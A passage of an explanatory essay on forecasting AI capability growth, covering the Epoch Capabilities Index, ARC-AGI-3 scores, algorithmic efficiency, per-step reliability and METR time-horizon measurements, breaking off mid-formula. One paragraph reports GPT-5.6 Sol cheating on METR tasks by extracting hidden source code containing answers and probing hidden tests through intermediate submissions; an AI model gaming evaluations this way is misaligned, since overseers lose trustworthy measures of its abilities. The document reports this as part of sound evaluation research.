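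The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's figures, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. But GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Most of the gain must then have come from later training, above all from teaching models to reason, which Pachocki notes does not lower a model's loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

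If the figures are roughly right, anyone who tracked only loss would have missed nearly three years of progress. In that case, the sceptics are right that scaling laws describe only loss, but their point also undermines forecasts of stagnation based on loss.

### One score from many benchmarks

A forecaster can also skip loss and measure abilities directly, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. To put tests of different difficulty on one scale, Ho and colleagues use the formula

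score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 a score of 88%. If the difficulty is 4, the scores are 0.1% and 1.7%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a large gap in scores on the first test but a very small one on the second. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 known scores together. Because many models have scores on several of the same tests, the program can compare two models that have no test in common.

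The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, yet the capability of the best models still rose in a nearly straight line over time. Within a family of models with the same training method, capability also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimate a slope that works out at about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is rough because each generation supplied only four models and the slopes varied from 0.28 to 0.46. Still, it is based on measurements that relate compute to abilities without using loss.

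The index gives a smoothly changing measure of average performance across many tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be hard to find. It works less well for any single test. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores. Claude models do better than it predicts on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and many are unlike real work.

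The naive forecast of 0.55 units a year has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When tested from September 2024, it was only slightly low, but the test covered just one year. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once, the best fit had the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. Over three years, the slower rate gives a gain of about 1.1 units and the faster one about 2.1. A forecast fitted only to the earlier data would therefore be far too low by 2027 if the faster rate lasted. The bend is uncertain, because the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

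### The current trend

Epoch's public index uses a different scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which republishes the data, warns that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful and that old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates. Epoch found that progress on this scale sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It later put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, starting from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was at 167 in September (Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra*). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable.

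Neighbouring leading models are often too close to rank. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and includes the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier. The rise of about 26 points from o1-mini to Fable 5 is much larger than such margins of error.

Epoch gives a rate of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's list of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But it fits OpenAI's loss figures, and it means the present rate depends on a method that is only about two years old. If reasoning stopped yielding gains and nothing replaced it, the rate would fall.

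The units of this index are arbitrary, so a straight line on it does not show that abilities grow linearly. Ho and colleagues found that each extra unit of capability multiplies the length of task a model can complete, so the same progress looks linear on the index and exponential in task length. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in compute brings linear or exponential growth in abilities.

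### Unfamiliar puzzles

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that new abilities would keep coming, mainly because models did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first version, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Memorising facts helps little. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

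The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. People can solve all of them. The best model at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The early scores gave almost no hint of this rise. Ho and colleagues say that researchers tend to overestimate how hard a new benchmark is when every model scores near zero on it.

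Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models. The higher one may be more useful for judging what a finished product can do. The 37-point gap between the harnesses is larger than most of the differences between models that people argue about, so a series of scores shows a trend only if the harness stays the same.

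Either score is good. Developers cannot see the games in the test, but they can train models on similar ones, so the results do not prove that a model can learn any new task. They do remove the evidence the 2024 argument relied on. The sceptics are still right that nobody can predict from a curve which skill comes next. At 14 points a year, the index would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 181 a year later, but nobody knows how to convert 181 into a list of the jobs a model could do.

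## How small gains add up

Larger training runs account for only part of the improvement from one release to the next. Developers also get more out of the same compute, train models further after they have learned to predict text, let them work longer on each problem, and build better software around them. Few of these gains look dramatic in a single release. But a long task gives a model many chances to fail, so a small cut in its error rate can let it finish much longer tasks.

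### More from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If that amount falls to a third in a year, efficiency has tripled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year, and the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold.

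*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools the estimates in the first four rows of this table. The last row comes from Ho and colleagues, who looked for newer models that matched an older model's capability with less compute.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
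| Compute to run an open model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Language-model gains that are the same at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | none reported |
| Newer models that match an older one with less training compute | about 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

Ho and colleagues call their direct comparisons quite unreliable, because they had few of them and because converting a short gap into a yearly rate magnifies any error. If two models released a month apart differ fivefold in compute for some unrelated reason, the calculation gives a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

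Tadepalli gives half the weight to the second row and estimates 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. At the central rate, a fixed amount of compute goes about 16 times as far after three years. At the low rate it goes 3.5 times as far, and at the high rate about 430 times. Prices are an even rougher guide. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that developers paid for to make models cheaper to run.

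The fourth row is so low because most efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels (Tadepalli cites 6,930-fold from the same work). Replacing the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of about 350. The better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found contributed another factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. In a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of better hardware would bring.

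Two changes account for nearly all of the progress in that record, which counts against the view that progress consists of many modest steps. But a breakthrough can look gradual. The transformer's advantage increased with compute, so developers gained it over several years as their training runs grew. If compute stopped growing, part of the yearly gain in efficiency would probably disappear too.

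Tadepalli also estimates how much software contributes to growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. The research organisation METR measures this length as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If the horizon grows in line with compute multiplied by efficiency, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency about 3.6-fold, software accounts for 46% of the growth, with a range from 31% to 71%. The capability index of Ho and colleagues gives a similar split, with 0.30 units a year from software and 0.27 from compute. Neither calculation has separate terms for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools, and there is much less evidence on those.

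### After the initial training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers don't have to supply a human example of every task, but they need a reliable way to score the answers, which is easiest to find in mathematics and programming.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's 2026 update, gives a rough idea of how large the effect may be. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The post links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, mainly because of the timing. But developers also started using much more compute per answer in the same period, so it is hard to tell which change caused the acceleration.

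More compute during use lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a long addition task. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly. Unlike a better training method, longer reasoning costs the user more with every task.

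Better tools can also greatly change results, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses probably explain much of the recent progress on METR's tasks. He has not measured how much they contributed, and a model also has to be good enough to use them.

### How reliability compounds

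The arithmetic that applied to ten-token answers also applies to long tasks. If one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task that the model can complete with probability s then has

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps.

| Success per step | Mistakes per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
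| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes its runs on a long task ten times as long, even though the same gain on a test of single steps looks like the end of progress. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short questions can therefore give an illusion of slowing progress. A model that doubles its run from 64 steps to 128 improves from 98.9% to 99.5% per step, and the next doubling takes only another 0.3 points. Compounding has little effect when accuracy is low. A rise from 50% to 70% per step would be a large gain on an exam, but it lengthens the run only from one step to two.

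If the steps in a task fail independently, a model must halve its error rate per step to double the length of task it can complete. Each halving is a smaller gain than the one before, but it may not be easier, since the last errors may be the hardest to remove. At recent rates of compute growth, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes around three years, but the task horizons METR measures have doubled in months. Either errors per step have fallen much faster than loss, or the assumption that steps fail independently is wrong.

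A model can also get further by catching its mistakes. If automatic tests catch nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, a model with 99% success per step performs like one with 99.9%. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) examined failed runs and found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

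Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

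The models made more mistakes as the runs went on, partly because of the mistakes they had already made. The more wrong answers the researchers put into a model's record of the conversation, the lower its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters had the same weakness. Qwen3's reasoning models did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Changing the harness to remove earlier answers from the record also helped ordinary models.

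In another test, the models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one go, with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If all steps are equally hard, GPT-5 got 99.99% of them right and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the run five times as long. The models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

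### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same reasoning to METR's tasks, with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

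Ord's model also predicts that horizons shorten as users demand more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, agents will complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they do so with 50% reliability. Ord's model has one constant and fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two.

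The fit was much worse for people. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the gap). Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

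The constant-failure-rate model does not fit AI agents that well either. It implies a 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a factor of four to six. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. METR had few long tasks, so the exact factor is uncertain, but failures do not seem to be evenly spread.

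Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which statisticians use for failure rates that change over time. With κ = 1 the rate is constant, and with κ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimated κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower. Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

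The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, since Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven of the 14 models.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on the easy half of its tasks and ten minutes on the hard half. On any one task, its failure rate is constant. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 44 minutes, about six times as long. The agent almost never completes hard tasks longer than an hour, so almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, and its failure rate appears to fall.

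Repeated runs of the same task can help separate bad luck from difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. Another analysis found that tasks have to be about 2.3 times shorter for an agent to be as likely to succeed in four runs out of four as in a single run. In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate would make that factor four, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The lower factor suggests either that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data. Separating the two explanations would take experiments with the same kind of work at several lengths,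 as in the running-total task.

This matters in practice because a second attempt helps an agent that failed through bad luck but not one that fails the same task every time. In the latter case, a user can learn which tasks to avoid, and the agent will be more reliable on the others than it is on average. The formula p^n shows why small gains can matter, but it is a poor way to calculate how reliable a particular agent will be.

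### Thresholds

Small gains can also carry a system past a threshold of usefulness, as Willison found with his coding tool. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person has to do the whole job if the attempt fails. The agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 3.6 hours because mistakes are hard to spot, it has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Improving from 85% to 92% would then make the agent useful, although it would save only about five minutes per job on average.

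The effect is larger when an unfinished task is worth little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. One model averaged 16 steps. Two months later, its successor completed all 32 in three out of ten attempts. If all steps were equally hard and every attempt ended at the first mistake, the models' success rates per step would be about 95.3% and 96.3%. A gain of one percentage point per step would then be enough to take a model from averaging half the steps to finishing the task in 30% of attempts.

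But the same calculation implies that the first model would already finish about 22% of its attempts. The average number of steps can therefore make a model look further from success than it is, unless a few hard steps are stopping it. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Other gains don't reach the level of reliability a particular user needs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon (the length of tasks a model can complete half the time) that METR had measured by then, but The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Users who needed an 80% success rate therefore gained little.

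Marcus makes a similar objection to METR's 50% horizon, which had reached 16 hours by May 2026. He points out that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability. If the failure rate is constant, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to 14 minutes at 99%, and on a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 it corresponds to less than a minute. On the Weibull curve, the horizon would have to double about six more times before a business that needs 99% reliability could hand over an hour-long task. Neither estimate of the 99% horizon is trustworthy, because both come from the part of the curve with the least data, but they show how much the 50% horizon can grow without changing what such a business does.

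### Gains that happen only once

Some improvements raise performance permanently but can be made only once, so further gains have to come from elsewhere. Tadepalli's two examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Reinforcement learning may have been a source of this kind. If it takes up 1% of a developer's training compute, increasing it tenfold requires only 9% more total compute. If it already takes up half, the same increase requires 5.5 times the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth will return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of training compute. Two years of fast growth would still leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend.

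Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says the faster growth of 2025 looks consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by growth close to the historical average. It also raises the possibility that reinforcement learning may bring diminishing returns unless developers improve the model they start from. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, which rose quickly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown, though some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent ones.

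Using more compute per answer also has a limit, because nobody will pay more for an answer than it is worth. *METR Time Horizons* reports Ord's view that this extra compute has been the main source of recent gains, in which case progress would soon slow. Cheaper chips and more efficient models raise the limit, though probably not as fast as spending per answer grew when developers first introduced reasoning models.

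The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the trend line for the period since reasoning models appeared. This is evidence against a temporary boost that ended in 2025, though a boost could still end in 2027. A series of one-off gains can produce a steady trend if each arrives before the last runs out, as reasoning did when returns from pretraining were weakening. Extending the trend assumes that developers will find the next gain before the current one runs out.

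## The trend in task length and two ways to extend it

Forecasters often extrapolate AI progress from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. The 50% horizon has risen from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to at least 16 hours in 2026. If the growth stays exponential, models will soon manage tasks that take people a month, but if it follows an S-curve, the horizon could level off well before that.

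### How METR measures a time horizon

Second Thoughts points out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that no single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a recent model. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them. The easiest set has 66 small steps from a programmer's work, each taking between one and 30 seconds. The middle set has tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The hardest set has machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

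METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

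Each agent then attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function as in the formula for Epoch's index. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

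METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the agent has a 91% chance of completing a task that takes people five minutes, 71% for one hour, 43% for eight hours and 28% for 24 hours. The two horizons are far apart because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR wants long tasks in which each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complex system where every repair uncovers a new fault.

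METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with 320 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. Between these two models, the horizon rose 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings in 273 days, so it doubled about every 113 days.

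### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's tracker.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
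|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

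In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent results. Before the correction, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. The January figures in the table also predate the correction and are probably somewhat high for the newest models.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. To show how much this matters, the last column of the next table gives the date when the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, if it grew at each rate from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

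| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Month-long tasks, at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The forecasts are 17 months apart although they use the same starting value and formula. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon matters less, since using either end of its confidence interval would move a date by at most about eight months. Anyone who extends the series therefore has to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 will last, which can't be determined from the straight line.

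The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. On the new set, GPT-4's horizon was 35% shorter than before and GPT-5's was 55% longer, so the measured trend became steeper without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which on identical tasks lowered GPT-4o's estimate and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's, each by about a third, although both new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. These differences are small compared with a rise from minutes to hours over three years, but they are large enough to distort a doubling time calculated from the last few models.

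### The ceiling reached in 2026

METR can locate a horizon only if an agent fails some of the tasks, and by early 2026 the best models failed too few of the long ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the test, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's horizon, which is why the confidence interval extends to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

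When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An estimate above 16 hours would therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the logistic curve. METR needs longer tasks, which are slow to make because timing a two-week task takes an expert two weeks.

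Cheating made the problem worse when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs. The two figures are over four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. METR does not consider either figure a reliable measurement.

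Marcus observes that this ceiling applies only at 50% success. The tests would still leave room for improvement if METR required 80%, and more at 95%. This is a good argument for watching the 80% horizon while the tests lack longer tasks. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour, and METR has plenty of tasks of that length.

METR has since changed what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another was to judge conceptual arguments. A broader update, published on 20 November 2026, includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that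 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. They rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is progress, but two ratings are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The November results therefore support the exponential trend for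 work that a computer can check, but don't show how far it applies to other work.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Witkin argues that METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first reason is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR concedes. The original paper listed five systematic differences from real work. For example, a program scores every task, so a good solution never depends on taste or on what a client really wanted. The agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone else, and it seldom has to conserve a limited resource. It is also rarely punished for a mistake, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's database can't just try again.

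These differences affect the level of the horizon. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its research tasks that take people two to four hours. Naam uses such figures to argue that the extrapolated horizons are far too long. METR also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The rate of growth may therefore carry over to other kinds of work better than any particular number of hours.

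Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own network. METR describes them as mostly graduates of the world's top 100 universities. If they are faster than ordinary professionals, METR's horizons are too short for comparison with ordinary workers. But they were also new to the projects, and METR thinks they took longer than an expert who already knew the code would. It recommends comparing a two-hour horizon with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

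If METR's human times were all twice the true values, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would not change. The same holds for any constant factor. An error that grows with task length is more serious, and METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. If the times for short tasks are correct but those for long tasks are twice what they should be, the horizon rose about 5.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time was about 18% longer. That would delay the forecasts in the table by a few months, but it would not turn exponential growth into a plateau.

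Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty. They praise the tasks, which are often challenging and mostly unpublished. One has a 3,000-word specification for software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task. But they find it strange to convert such problems into hours and then describe an AI system by the hours at which it succeeds half the time (Marcus, *The latest AI scaling graph*). A person may need a long time because a job is hard or because it is tedious, and software handles some tedious jobs instantly.

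The time people need for tasks explains much of the tasks' average difficulty for AI models, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will complete a particular task. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), human time was a strong predictor of success, and the models of that period almost always completed the shortest tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, however, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

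Marcus adds that a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects for months or years, so tests that last a day or two favour AI. This objection weakens as METR adds longer tasks, but no measurement yet covers a project of that length. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that readers who took the graph as proof of AGI within five years had misread it, and that it was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time.

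### An S-curve through the same data

METR extends its series with an exponential curve because that curve fits better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. It rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the ceiling of an S-curve.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached a different result. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They fitted the curve

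h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and the two δs set how fast the curve rises and when. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Horizons were then around 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

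Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about five minutes and 18 minutes. But measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at four minutes is wrong by a factor of about 120, but that four-minute error counts the same as an error of about 2% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and also because their curves have more adjustable constants and are tested only on the data they were fitted to.

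Neither scale is simply correct. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 10 hours to 11. A forecast of when the horizon will reach a month avoids this problem because it concerns only the horizon. But a fit that leaves out all the early models discards much of the evidence about how the horizon grows.

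### Two sources of growth

Ge and colleagues have a better argument for a plateau than the fit alone. They think recent growth combines progress in base models, which came from larger training runs and better data, with a separate boost from training models to reason. The two multiply each other. If a base model has a ten-minute horizon and reasoning multiplies it by eight, the result is 80 minutes. Their formula is

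h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

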